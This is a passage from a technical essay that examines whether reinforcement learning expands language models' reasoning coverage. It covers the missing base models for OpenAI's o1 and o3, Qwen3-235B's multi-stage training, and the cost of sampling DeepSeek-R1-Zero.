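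Relying on Qwen adds another uncertainty because Alibaba has not published the full training data for Qwen2.5. Wen and colleagues point out that the base model may have been trained on some of the benchmark problems. If so, it might reproduce a memorized solution when given many attempts, and its coverage would then overstate its reasoning ability. Other base models may have been trained on different problems, or on far more worked solutions.

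Yue and colleagues found that the gap narrowed similarly in a preliminary test of one much stronger pair, Mistral's Magistral Medium and its starting model. Nobody outside the developer can run even that test on most leading reasoning models.

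## OpenAI's o1 and o3: a starting point that was never published

The test can't be run on o1, the model that made reasoning models famous. Yue and colleagues left it out because its base model is not accessible, and its successor, o3, has the same problem. OpenAI sells access to the finished models but has not released or identified the checkpoint from which their reinforcement learning began, nor has it described the training stages that came before and after. Outsiders have tried to work out which older models o1 and o3 came from, and at least one person has used an older base model as a substitute.

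### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, credits a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" with teaching the model to use its chain of thought. It compares o1 throughout with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time, but does not say that OpenAI built o1 from it. The training section of the *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the safety document for the next generation, also attributes the models' reasoning to reinforcement learning and does not name a starting model.

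A chart in the o1 announcement plots the model's accuracy on AIME against the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, so OpenAI must have scored versions of the model with different amounts of training. But the chart shows only pass@1, which both sides of the dispute agree reinforcement learning raises. Sampling an early and a late version a thousand times per problem would have shown whether coverage rose too.

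OpenAI did disclose the starting point for one descendant of o1. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the company made o1-ioi, its entry for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, by resuming reinforcement learning from the o1 checkpoint with an emphasis on hard programming problems. OpenAI went on to sell o1 but kept o1-ioi in-house.

The o1-ioi scores also reflect both training and a method for choosing among answers. The system wrote many candidate programs per problem and submitted 50 of them. It scored 213 points, and OpenAI calculated that 50 random picks would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score was 362, above the gold-medal threshold. That figure is close to a measure of coverage, but the announcement has no matching figure for o1.

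Outsiders have proposed different accounts of the missing stages. *o1 a technical primer* describes the simplest possibility, that reinforcement learning alone taught the model to search for solutions within its chain of thought. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that OpenAI combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on high-quality solutions. A company can produce such solutions by running its best model up to 1,000 times on a problem and keeping the most common answer. *What is o3's base model?*, a forum post written before o3's release, argues by analogy with DeepSeek's R1 that OpenAI made o1 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on worked solutions and then training it with reinforcement learning.

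If there was such a fine-tuning stage, reinforcement learning began from a model that OpenAI has never sold. Anyone comparing GPT-4o with o1 would then credit reinforcement learning with whatever the fine-tuning added. GPT-4o as sold isn't a true base model. AI Futures Project calls it one for convenience, but notes that it has already had some training to follow instructions.

### Clues to a model's ancestry

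Outsiders guess at a model's origins by comparing its published details with those of older models. They most often compare the price and the knowledge cutoff, the date when the training text ends.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 at launch; June 2024 in ChatGPT from January 2025 | $2.50 / $10 |
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | $2 / $8 |
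| o1 | October 2023 | $15 / $60 |
| o3 before June 2025 | June 2024 | $10 / $40 |
| o3 from June 2025 | June 2024 | $2 / $8 |
| o3-pro | June 2024 | $20 / $80 |

AI Futures Project doubts that fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can change a model's knowledge cutoff, so it considers a reasoning model very unlikely to come from a base model with a different cutoff. By this test, o1 could have been built on GPT-4o. OpenAI's developer page for o1 gives a cutoff of 1 October 2023, and TechTarget lists October 2023 for GPT-4o at launch.

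The clue fails when a developer updates a model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 29 January 2025 say that GPT-4o's cutoff in ChatGPT moved from November 2023 to June 2024. (Sources differ by a month on the earlier date, which suggests that these dates are approximate.) AI Futures Project allows for this possibility and would count a model with extra pretraining on recent text as a new base model.

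Distillation causes a different error. *What is o3's base model?* took o3-mini's late-2023 cutoff, which GPT-4o and o1 share, as strong evidence that the full o3 came from GPT-4o. A commenter objected that OpenAI might have distilled o3 into an older small model, in which case the small model's cutoff would not be evidence about o3. The commenter said a later cutoff for the full o3 would be convincing evidence against GPT-4o. When o3 came out, it did have a later cutoff, 1 June 2024 according to OpenAI's *o3* page. But by then GPT-4o also had a version with a June 2024 cutoff, so the date did not settle whether o3 came from GPT-4o.

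Larger models cost more to run, so AI Futures Project assumes that models with similar prices are probably similar in size. The price of o3 shows how misleading this assumption can be. The software developer Willison (2025) reported that OpenAI cut it by 80% in June 2025 "for the very same model", and that an employee credited engineers who had made the model cheaper to run. Before the cut, o3 cost four times as much as GPT-4o. Afterwards it cost a fifth less than GPT-4o and the same as GPT-4.1.

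Reasoning models also come in versions that do more computation per answer. OpenAI says o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3, but the price on its *o3-pro* page is ten times as high. Profit margins also vary. GPT-4.5's output costs about 15 times as much as GPT-4o's, but AI Futures Project estimates that GPT-4.5 is only about five times the size, partly because it suspects that OpenAI set a high price to discourage use.

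A bigger model tends to be slower because the hardware has to read the model's weights from memory to generate each token. Chips, software and the number of other customers also affect speed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) includes measurements of tokens per second for OpenAI's models on abstract visual puzzles. Both o3-mini and o4-mini ran faster at the low reasoning setting than at medium or high, so someone who knew only the speeds might have mistaken one model at different settings for two models. The foundation suspected some difference in the algorithms but could not identify it.

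The **tokenizer** splits text into tokens. A model learns in terms of its own tokens, so developers rarely change the tokenizer after pretraining, and two models with different tokenizers probably have different origins. A shared tokenizer is only weak evidence that two models have the same origin, because a developer can use one tokenizer for many separate models. For example, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small Pythia models that share a tokenizer but were pretrained separately, from different random weights and with the data in a different order.

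Their paper is about a more unusual clue, subliminal learning. A model with some preference, such as a favourite animal, writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picks up the preference. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, mostly failed to produce it between models with different initial weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass preferences to each other, which seemed to indicate a common origin.

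Tang and colleagues found that the sign is unreliable. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of training runs produced a stronger preference than any control run did. When the initial weights and data order both differed, 19% still did. The median effect in those cases was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 for copies, but the largest was 61. The effect could also be much stronger with one model as the teacher than with the other. OpenAI doesn't let customers fine-tune o3, so outsiders could try the method only with o3 as the teacher.

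Employees sometimes mention a model's origins in passing. Michelle Pokrass of OpenAI said in a 2025 podcast interview that the standard-size GPT-4.1 was "a mid-train" and "a freshness update", while its mini and nano versions had new pretraining. This is better evidence than any price because Pokrass was in a position to know. But she did not name the older model underneath, and a spoken remark can be read in more than one way.

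### Where o3 came from

OpenAI has used the name o3 for two different models, as it confirmed to ARC Prize. It showed the first in December 2024 and released the second in April 2025. On the first version of ARC Prize's puzzles, the December preview scored 76% with its lower computing budget and 88% with its higher one. The released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI also disclosed that the preview's training had included 75% of that puzzle dataset, and that it had fine-tuned the released version for chat and other products. The two models may therefore have had different base models.

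AI Futures Project guesses that the December model came from GPT-4o and the April model from GPT-4.1, which was cheaper to run. It thought GPT-4.5 a less likely source for the December model, given press rumours and the computing power required in so short a time. *What is o3's base model?* proposes GPT-4o after fine-tuning on o1's outputs. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, state as fact in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that GPT-4o is the base model of o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, but they offer no evidence.

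Pokrass's remark could reconcile the two main answers. If the older model underneath GPT-4.1 is GPT-4o's pretrained model, an o3 built on GPT-4.1 would also descend from GPT-4o. AI Futures Project seems to assume instead that GPT-4.1 had its own pretraining. The cutoff is evidence against the released o3 being built directly on the original GPT-4o, but it can't show whether o3 was built on GPT-4.1 or on a refreshed GPT-4o.

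Knowing that two models share their pretraining isn't enough to test what reinforcement learning added. Mid-training can include large numbers of worked solutions, so a later base model may reason better than an earlier one before reinforcement learning starts. If OpenAI did fine-tune GPT-4o on o1's outputs to start o3, the starting checkpoint had already learned from a model trained by reinforcement learning.

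Uncertainty about whether o1 and o3 share a base model limits what anyone can conclude from the improvement between them. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports scaling up reinforcement learning by "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* uses a tenfold increase from o1 to o3 in its projections. The improvement would be good evidence of what more reinforcement learning can do for single-attempt accuracy if the base model stayed the same, but part of the gain could come from a new base model.

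Kourabi and Patel take the first view and attribute 18 months of OpenAI's progress to "post-training and scaling up RL compute alone". But they also report that OpenAI feeds data from its training programmes back into mid-training, and that this improves performance generally. That makes their claim hard to accept, because a model that has been through new mid-training has a new base model in the sense that matters for the test, even if nobody repeated the pretraining.

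### What the interface withholds

OpenAI also limits what outsiders can learn about the finished models, most importantly by hiding the chain of thought. Since o1, it has shown users a model-written summary instead of the original text. OpenAI's stated reasons included competitive advantage and user experience. It also wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, which requires not training the model to restrict what it writes there, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered text.

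Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether correct answers came from sound reasoning, and Wen and colleagues did so with an automated judge. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for o1 and o3 without the original reasoning text, because a summary may omit or correct a false step.

Customers mostly can't get token probabilities either. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that most GPT-5 models return an error saying log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". GPT-5.1 did return some. Token probabilities would help researchers measure how concentrated a model's answers are, and so judge whether training has reduced their variety.

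Control over sampling is also limited. A user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* tried to set one of the smaller GPT-5 models to a temperature of 0.1 and learned that it accepts only the default of 1. NVIDIA's *openai reasoning* documentation describes a routine that deletes the temperature setting from requests to OpenAI's reasoning models, because most of them reject it. By August 2026 more models accepted the setting, but only with reasoning switched off, according to a user's post in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*. A tester therefore can't repeat Yue and colleagues' check on lost variety, which involved raising the trained model's temperature.

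Researchers can still measure pass@k on the finished model, because OpenAI offers developers a fixed, dated version of o3. Making 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem would take about a billion tokens, which would cost roughly $8,000 at o3's reduced price and $60,000 at o1's. A university group could afford the first and perhaps the second, but it would have no base model curve to compare the result with.

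In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can run them without the interface restrictions, so a tester can read the whole chain of thought, choose the temperature and compute every token's probability. But these are finished reasoning models, and the tester would still need the checkpoints from before their reinforcement learning to plot the comparison curve.

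### An older base model as a stand-in

In an online discussion of Yue and colleagues' paper, one participant tried the paper's perplexity test on o4-mini, the smaller OpenAI model released alongside o3. The participant used gpt-4-base, the base model of the original GPT-4, in place of the missing starting checkpoint because no other model reliably returned probabilities for supplied text. The participant gave o4-mini a prompt from OpenAI's documentation that asked for a short script to swap the rows and columns of a matrix, and then measured the probability gpt-4-base assigned to each token of the answer.

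| Text that gpt-4-base scored | Average log-probability of the actual token | Average log-probability of its favourite token at the same point |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini's answer | −0.90 | −0.40 |
| gpt-4-base's own answer, at temperature 1 | −1.87 | −0.72 |

Values closer to zero mean the text was more predictable to the model. Under gpt-4-base, o4-mini's answer had a perplexity of about 2.5, and gpt-4-base's own answer had one of about 6.5, so o4-mini's text was the more predictable of the two. Yue and colleagues had found a similar pattern with a small Qwen model and its trained version. The result may suggest that o4-mini's reasoning was already in GPT-4, but it does not establish this.

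The result can't support that, for two reasons. First, OpenAI hides o4-mini's chain of thought, so gpt-4-base scored only the finished answer, and a clean script can look ordinary however much work went into finding it. Second, the task was too easy to reveal a new ability, since swapping rows and columns is a standard exercise that appears all over the web.

The right-hand column suggests a more ordinary explanation for the difference. Even gpt-4-base's most likely next token had a higher probability along o4-mini's answer than along its own, which means that o4-mini's text was easier to predict at most points, regardless of who wrote it. Code and tidy explanations are easy to predict in this way. A base model sampled at temperature 1 often wanders into odd text, after which the next token is harder to predict.

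As in the Qwen test, the average per token doesn't measure the chance of solving the problem. gpt-4-base would almost never write exactly o4-mini's text, but it could still solve the problem easily, because many other texts are also correct. To find out how often it does, someone has to sample it and run the scripts.

gpt-4-base may also be the wrong model for this comparison. AI Futures Project guesses that o4-mini came from GPT-4.1 mini, which according to Pokrass had new pretraining. If so, gpt-4-base isn't an ancestor of o4-mini, and its probabilities reflect how predictable the answer is for a different model with older training data. Yue and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness. They had o1 write eight answers to each of two AIME problems and scored them with Qwen2.5-7B, which can show how unlikely o1's answers are under Qwen, but not under the model o1 started from.

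Sampling an older base model would be more informative than scoring text with it, but only if the model succeeded. If gpt-4-base solved a hard problem several times in a thousand attempts, with sound reasoning, then an OpenAI model had the ability to solve it before any reasoning model existed, and reinforcement learning probably did not create that ability. If gpt-4-base failed every time, the ability could have come later from better pretraining, mid-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

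## Qwen3-235B: reinforcement learning mixed with other training stages

Alibaba has disclosed far more about Qwen3-235B-A22B than OpenAI has about o3. Anyone can download the finished model, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes every stage of its training. Yue and colleagues still left it out of their comparison because its training combined RLVR with fine-tuning on long chains of thought, which they thought made it impossible to isolate the effect of RLVR.

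That is true for anyone who has only the finished model. But partway through training, the Qwen Team had two checkpoints that differed only by reinforcement learning, and it published a score for each.

### The stages and their data

Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 22 billion of them to process each token.

Pretraining used about 36 trillion tokens in three phases. The first used more than 30 trillion tokens of general text in 119 languages. The second used about 5 trillion tokens from a mix with more science, mathematics, code, reasoning and synthetic text, and the third used a few hundred billion tokens, mostly from long documents. Many developers would call the last two phases mid-training. Four more training stages followed pretraining.

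| Stage | Training data | AIME 2024 score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 36 trillion tokens | No score |
| 1. Cold start (long chain-of-thought fine-tuning) | Selected solutions, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B | 70.1% |
| 2. Reasoning reinforcement learning | 3,995 problems with checkable answers | 85.1% |
| 3. Thinking mode fusion (more fine-tuning) | Solutions from the stage 2 model, plus direct answers without reasoning | No score |
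| 4. General reinforcement learning | More than 20 kinds of task | 85.7% |

For the cold start, the Qwen Team collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science that had verified answers or test cases. It dropped any that an older model could answer without writing out its reasoning. QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba reasoning model, wrote several solutions to each remaining problem, and the team discarded solutions that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed. The team used few examples and few training steps to leave room for improvement in the next stage.

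The reasoning reinforcement learning stage used GRPO on 3,995 problems that were new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach. Over 170 training steps, the share of failed attempts on AIME 2024 fell from 29.9% to 14.9%.

This before-and-after comparison uses the right two checkpoints but covers only average accuracy. The Qwen Team scored its finished models on AIME by drawing 64 answers per problem. If it scored these two checkpoints the same way, it already had the data to calculate pass@64 and see whether coverage had changed.

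Thinking mode fusion taught the model to answer either with or without a chain of thought. The team made the examples with reasoning by giving the cold-start problems to the stage 2 model and keeping a selection of its answers. General reinforcement learning then trained skills such as following instructions and using tools. Its rewards came from fixed rules, a model that compared answers with a reference, and a reward model trained on human preferences.

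The last two stages also changed the model's reasoning scores. The Qwen Team published stage-by-stage results for Qwen3-32B, a smaller model in the same family. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 83.8% after reasoning reinforcement learning to 81.4% at the end of training, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell from 68.4% to 65.7%. Over the same two stages, its score on an in-house test of tool use rose from 63.3% to 85.5%. The team suspects that broader training weakened some specialised skills, and it accepted the trade-off. The finished model is therefore an imperfect substitute for the stage 2 checkpoint.

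### What outsiders can download

The Qwen Team published benchmark scores for the base model of Qwen3-235B, such as 71.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. But it did not release that base model or the one for Qwen3-32B. A user asked for both on Qwen3-235B's page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share model weights.

Alibaba has not released the base models of the only two Qwen3 models that went through all four training stages. The six smaller models have public base models, but the Qwen Team made the finished versions mainly by distillation from the larger models. Users opened at least six discussions on the Qwen3-32B page to ask for its base model. The last, by Linksome, is titled *WHEN WILL THE BASE MODEL BE RELEASED*.

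Even with the base model, a tester could not repeat the comparison between 70.1% and 85.1%, because reinforcement learning began from the cold-start checkpoint, which Alibaba has not released either.

### Other sources of reasoning ability

Anyone who compared the base model with the finished one would credit reinforcement learning with the effects of every training stage in between. The most obvious error would come from the cold start, because training on a capable teacher's solutions can add reasoning without reinforcement learning. The teacher, QwQ-32B, has about a seventh as many parameters as Qwen3-235B, but it scored 79.5% on AIME 2024. The Qwen Team gives no AIME score for the base model, so the contribution of QwQ's solutions is unknown.

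For Qwen3-8B, we can roughly estimate how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. In *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the Ling Team at Inclusion AI measured the Qwen3-8B base model at 13.5% on AIME 2025. The Qwen Team's distilled version scored 42.8%, and reinforcement learning raised that to 55.5% in a separate experiment. The total gain over the base model was 42 points, but 29 of those came before reinforcement learning started. The two teams may have used different prompts and settings, so the split is approximate.

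Reinforcement learning's share of the improvement can be even smaller. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model for images and text that averaged 49.5 after fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions. Reinforcement learning then added only 1.4 points.

After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-235B scored 5.6 points higher than its teacher, QwQ-32B, so it did more than copy the teacher. The higher score doesn't show that it learned new methods, because a much larger model may apply the same methods more reliably.

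Mid-training can also supply worked solutions before fine-tuning. The Qwen Team used older Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code for pretraining. The team does not say how much of this text is worked solutions.

The Ling Team added chains of thought to the last 600 billion tokens of mid-training for its Ling 2.0 models. To measure how much such data can matter, it compared base models trained with and without it.

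| Base model | Benchmark | Without chain-of-thought data | With chain-of-thought data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-2.0 (16 billion parameters) | AIME 2025 | 2.1% | 43.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | MATH | 62.0% | 82.5% |
| Ling-1T (1 trillion parameters) | MATH | 67.4% | 82.8% |
| Ling-1T | Omni-MATH | 35.7% | 33.6% |
| Ling-1T | MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.9% | 86.0% |

The benefit was uneven, and general knowledge barely changed. But on AIME 2025, two versions of the same small model, both of which count as base models, differed by almost 42 points. If reinforcement learning began from the stronger version and a tester compared the result with the weaker one, the tester would also credit reinforcement learning with those 42 points.

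Reinforcement learning that reaches a model through its supervised data is the hardest influence to remove. Alibaba trained QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026), so the cold start could pass on whatever QwQ had learned that way. In stage 3, Qwen3-235B trained on answers from its own stage 2 checkpoint, which had just been through reinforcement learning. Selecting a model's better answers and training on them also rewards success, much as reinforcement learning does, although it is usually called supervised fine-tuning.

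This makes the Qwen Team's most informative experiment hard to interpret. The team trained one copy of the distilled Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. It trained another copy by a second form of distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns to match a larger model's token probabilities on them.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@64 | Training cost (GPU hours) |
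|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled starting checkpoint | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.8% | 83.3% | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 83.3% | 17,920 |
| After further distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 65.5% | 86.7% | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy by more than 12 points on both contests but did not change pass@64, while distillation raised the number of problems solved by one on each contest. The Qwen Team concludes that distillation expanded the range of problems the model could solve and reinforcement learning did not. But each contest has only 30 problems, and the starting checkpoint already solved 27 of one and 25 of the other, which left eight unsolved problems across the two.

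The starting checkpoint had also learned from larger Qwen3 models that Alibaba had trained with reinforcement learning. If that training gave the teachers new abilities, the student could have learned them before its own reinforcement learning began. The unchanged pass@64 therefore shows that this run added no measurable coverage to this checkpoint, but not whether reinforcement learning had earlier added coverage to the teachers.

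### Why subtraction fails

Even with many scores, one can subtract the contribution of fine-tuning and credit the rest to reinforcement learning only if each stage adds the same amount whatever came before it. The invented scores below are for one base model trained in four ways.

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 20 | 50 |
| With fine-tuning | 60 | 70 |

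Reinforcement learning adds 30 points to the base model but only 10 to the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning adds 40 points to the base model and 20 to the model trained by reinforcement learning. If the two gains over the base model added up, the model with both stages would score 20 + 40 + 30 = 90. It scores 70, because 20 points' worth of ability could have come from either stage. For example, both stages might teach the model to check its work.

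Averaging over the two orders gives reinforcement learning (30 + 10)/2 = 20 points and fine-tuning (40 + 20)/2 = 30, which add up to the total gain of 50. Game theorists call this rule the Shapley value and use it to divide a payoff among partners. But the 20 points are a convention for sharing credit, since reinforcement learning never raised any model's score by 20 in this example. Dividing the 50 points in proportion to what each stage achieves alone would give reinforcement learning about 21, and crediting the stages in the order developers normally use would give it 10.

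One training stage can also make another more effective. If the base model almost never solves a training problem, reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the base model's score only from 20 to 22, and the other scores stay the same. It then adds 2 points on its own and 10 after fine-tuning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), which reviews work on what a base model's abilities imply for later training, describes methods that use this effect by adding supervised solutions only for questions the model can't yet solve.

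The published AIME 2024 scores for Qwen3-235B, 70.1 and 85.1, fill only the bottom row of such a table and leave the top row empty.

The invented table is also too simple because it leaves out the order of training, which can affect the final model. *SRFT* (2025) compared the two orders and found that fine-tuning after reinforcement learning gave worse results on every benchmark than the usual order. The bottom right cell would therefore need two scores, one for each order.

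A higher score before reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a higher score after it, either. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) challenges the common assumption that it does, and *Primitives and Paths* cites evidence that a checkpoint with better accuracy after fine-tuning can end up worse after identical reinforcement learning. However, the experiments with the 3-billion-parameter image and text model showed a strong positive link between performance before and after reinforcement learning. Both findings could be right, because those experiments varied the source of the solutions. Better solutions may help throughout, whereas long training on the same solutions may raise the score before reinforcement learning but leave less room for improvement during it.

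Developers plan around this interaction, which is why the Qwen Team kept its cold start short. For its non-reasoning models, the Ling Team chose starting checkpoints partly by whether they could solve problems under the best available prompt, rather than by their ordinary accuracy. The size of a reinforcement learning gain therefore depends partly on how much improvement the developer left for that stage.

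Some of the gain may also be recovery of abilities the base model already had. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning mainly restored performance on unfamiliar tasks that the fine-tuning had damaged, and could not restore it if the fine-tuning had gone on too long. Suppose a base model solves 50 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles, the fine-tuned model solves only 40 of those 50, and reinforcement learning brings back the other ten. Comparing only the last two checkpoints would show a gain of ten puzzles, even though the base model could already solve them.

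### Which checkpoints a tester needs

The effect of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-235B, as Alibaba trained it, is well defined. Measuring it requires many samples from both the cold-start checkpoint and the checkpoint from the end of stage 2. Comparing these with the base model as well can show whether apparent gains only restore abilities lost during the cold start. Alibaba had all three models, so Yue and colleagues' objection is about what outsiders can obtain, and Alibaba could remove it by releasing the checkpoints.

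Measuring what reinforcement learning would have added on its own requires the base model and a copy of it trained by reinforcement learning alone. The Qwen Team describes no such copy of the 235-billion-parameter model, so someone would have to train one, which takes far more computing power than sampling. DeepSeek trained a model of this kind, R1-Zero, from a base model with 671 billion parameters.

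Neither measurement can replace the other. In the invented table, the gain is 10 points for a model that has already been fine-tuned and 30 points for one that hasn't. An evaluator needs the gain from an existing model's current state to estimate what another round of reinforcement learning might do to it. Testing whether reinforcement learning can produce reasoning without a teacher requires the gain from a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, and even that result would depend on the base model and its mid-training data. *Primitives and Paths* makes the same point about experiments on unfinished base models, where the effect of reinforcement learning depended on earlier training.

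Measuring how much reinforcement learning contributed to the finished Qwen3-235B is harder still. The stage 2 model generated the reasoning examples for stage 3, so a tester who left out stage 2 would have to generate new examples with the cold-start model and run the later stages again. The resulting model would also differ in its training data, and stage 4 would still include reinforcement learning.

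### Ring-1T

The Ling Team's Ring-1T raises the same problem and is about four times as large, with a trillion parameters, about 50 billion of them active for each token. The team released the finished weights. According to *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the team trained it from Ling-1T-base using long chain-of-thought fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and general reinforcement learning based on human feedback.

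The team openly describes the fine-tuning, which made three passes over data that was 46% mathematics, 26% science and engineering, 20% code and 8% other material. In the first reinforcement learning stage, each step used 480 problems and eight answers per problem, each up to 65,536 tokens long.

Qwen3 and Ring-1T were trained in the same kinds of stages in nearly the same order, but fine-tuning had a different role in each. The Qwen Team wanted its cold-start fine-tuning to teach basic patterns with as little data as possible. The Ling Team describes large-scale fine-tuning that taught both general reasoning and skills for particular subjects. If reinforcement learning added fewer points to Ring-1T than to Qwen3-235B, that might be because fine-tuning had already taught Ring-1T more.

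The finished Ring-1T scored 93.4% on AIME 2025, but the Ling Team states a score from before reinforcement learning only for a much smaller model, Ring-mini-2.0. That model started at 63% on AIME 2025 and gained "over 14%", presumably in percentage points. Its relatives make it possible to reconstruct a rough sequence for models with about 16 billion parameters:

- 2% for the base model without chain-of-thought data in mid-training
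- 44% for the base model with that data
- 63% for Ring-mini-2.0 before this run of reinforcement learning
- at least 77% after it

The scores come from two reports that may have tested the models differently, and the 63% model may have had other training besides fine-tuning. Still, only about 14 of the 75 points between the first and last scores came from that run of reinforcement learning.

Comparing Ring-1T with Ling-1T, the Ling Team's non-reasoning model, can't show what reinforcement learning added to either. The two have similar names and come from the same base model, but the team gave Ling-1T separate fine-tuning and its own reinforcement learning. A proper test would start from the checkpoint at the end of Ring-1T's fine-tuning.

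### How common the problem is

Mixed pipelines are normal for large open-weight reasoning models. Hu and colleagues trace the recipe to DeepSeek-R1, whose developers found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced poorly structured text that mixed languages. Fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning fixed these problems and improved performance, so most developers have little to gain from using reinforcement learning alone. According to *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), the Chinese company Meituan trained its reasoning model on reasoning data in mid-training, then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples, and then applied reinforcement learning. The K2 Team's largest model and Zyphra's ZAYA1-8B, both from 2026, were also trained with mixed pipelines.

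Some models released in 2026 come with base models, but the known cases are too few to give a rate. The K2 Team released checkpoints from every stage of training, and Alibaba released a base model for at least one small member of its Qwen3.5 family, with 9 billion parameters. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers ten open-weight architectures from January and February alone, including Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, but it focuses on architecture and omits most training details. A useful count would have to check each release for both the base model and the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began.

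Developers sometimes advertise a base model that nobody else can test. Alibaba reported that Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B's base model beat Qwen3-32B's base model at a tenth of the training cost. In *No base model*, a discussion on Hugging Face, the user ricardo-rei asked whether Alibaba would release it, and another user checked the published collection and did not find it. Qwen3-32B's base model was also unavailable.

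The word "base" in a model's name doesn't specify what training the model has had. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-9B-Base as a "pre-trained only model", but a user who wanted a starting checkpoint as close as possible to a clean base model still had to ask on Hugging Face which stages it had been through. Even a pretrained-only model can have been trained on large numbers of worked solutions, as the Ling 2.0 base models were. A tester can measure what reinforcement learning adds to such a checkpoint, but without a description of the mid-training data, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the checkpoint's reasoning came from the outputs of earlier reasoning models.

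## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: public weights that were too costly to sample

DeepSeek-R1-Zero avoids the problems that ruled out o1 and Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek made it by applying only reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, and published the weights of both models. Each has 671 billion parameters, nearly 100 times as many as the Qwen models in most published tests. Comparing the two at large k would help show whether the curves cross only for small models.

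Early experiments described in *DeepSeek-R1* suggest that a model's size may affect how much it gains from pure RL. Pure RL did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which fell into repetition as their answers grew longer. Only models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. Size isn't the only factor, though, because a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did improve in another run.

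Yue and colleagues found no public service that hosted R1-Zero, so they ran it themselves. It generated about 50 tokens per second, and its answers could be up to 32,000 tokens long. They judged pass@k "currently impractical" and paid to use Mistral's Magistral Medium instead.

### What the sampling would cost

At 50 tokens per second, a full-length answer from R1-Zero takes 640 seconds. A test with 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems needs 30,720 answers, which would take about 228 days to generate one after another.

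Most answers stop well before the limit. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on problems from 2024 mathematics contests, and R1-Zero's answers may be of similar length. A server can also generate many answers at once, because each time it reads the model's weights from memory it can add a token to every answer in the batch. This slows each answer but increases total output.

| Assumptions | Time for 30,720 answers |
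|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens per answer, one answer at a time | 228 days |
| 8,793 tokens per answer, one answer at a time | 63 days |
| 8,793 tokens per answer, 64 at a time, each at half speed | 2 days |

Achieving the last row takes some engineering, because all 671 billion of the model's parameters have to be in memory even though it uses only 37 billion for each token. Even at one byte each, they don't fit on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, so a tester has to spread the model over several machines. If 50 tokens per second was the total output of Yue and colleagues' system, rather than the speed of a single answer, they would have needed more hardware or better software to get close to two days.

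DeepSeek had already built such a system for training. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during its reinforcement learning, which took roughly 198 hours on 512 chips and cost $202,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Testing both models would take 61,440 answers, about 1.2% as many, and cost about $2,300 at the same rate per answer. An outside group would probably pay more, because its software would be less efficient and AIME problems may need longer answers than the average training question. Still, the obstacles are money and engineering, which a well-equipped laboratory could overcome.

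OpenRouter's *DeepSeek R1 Zero* (2025), a listing on a marketplace for hosted models, shows that R1-Zero was free to use there from 6 March 2025, but that no provider has served it since 23 October. Free services often limit the number of requests, so the hosted version might not have been much use for a test of this size. A tester would still have needed access to V3-Base.

### What DeepSeek's own results leave open

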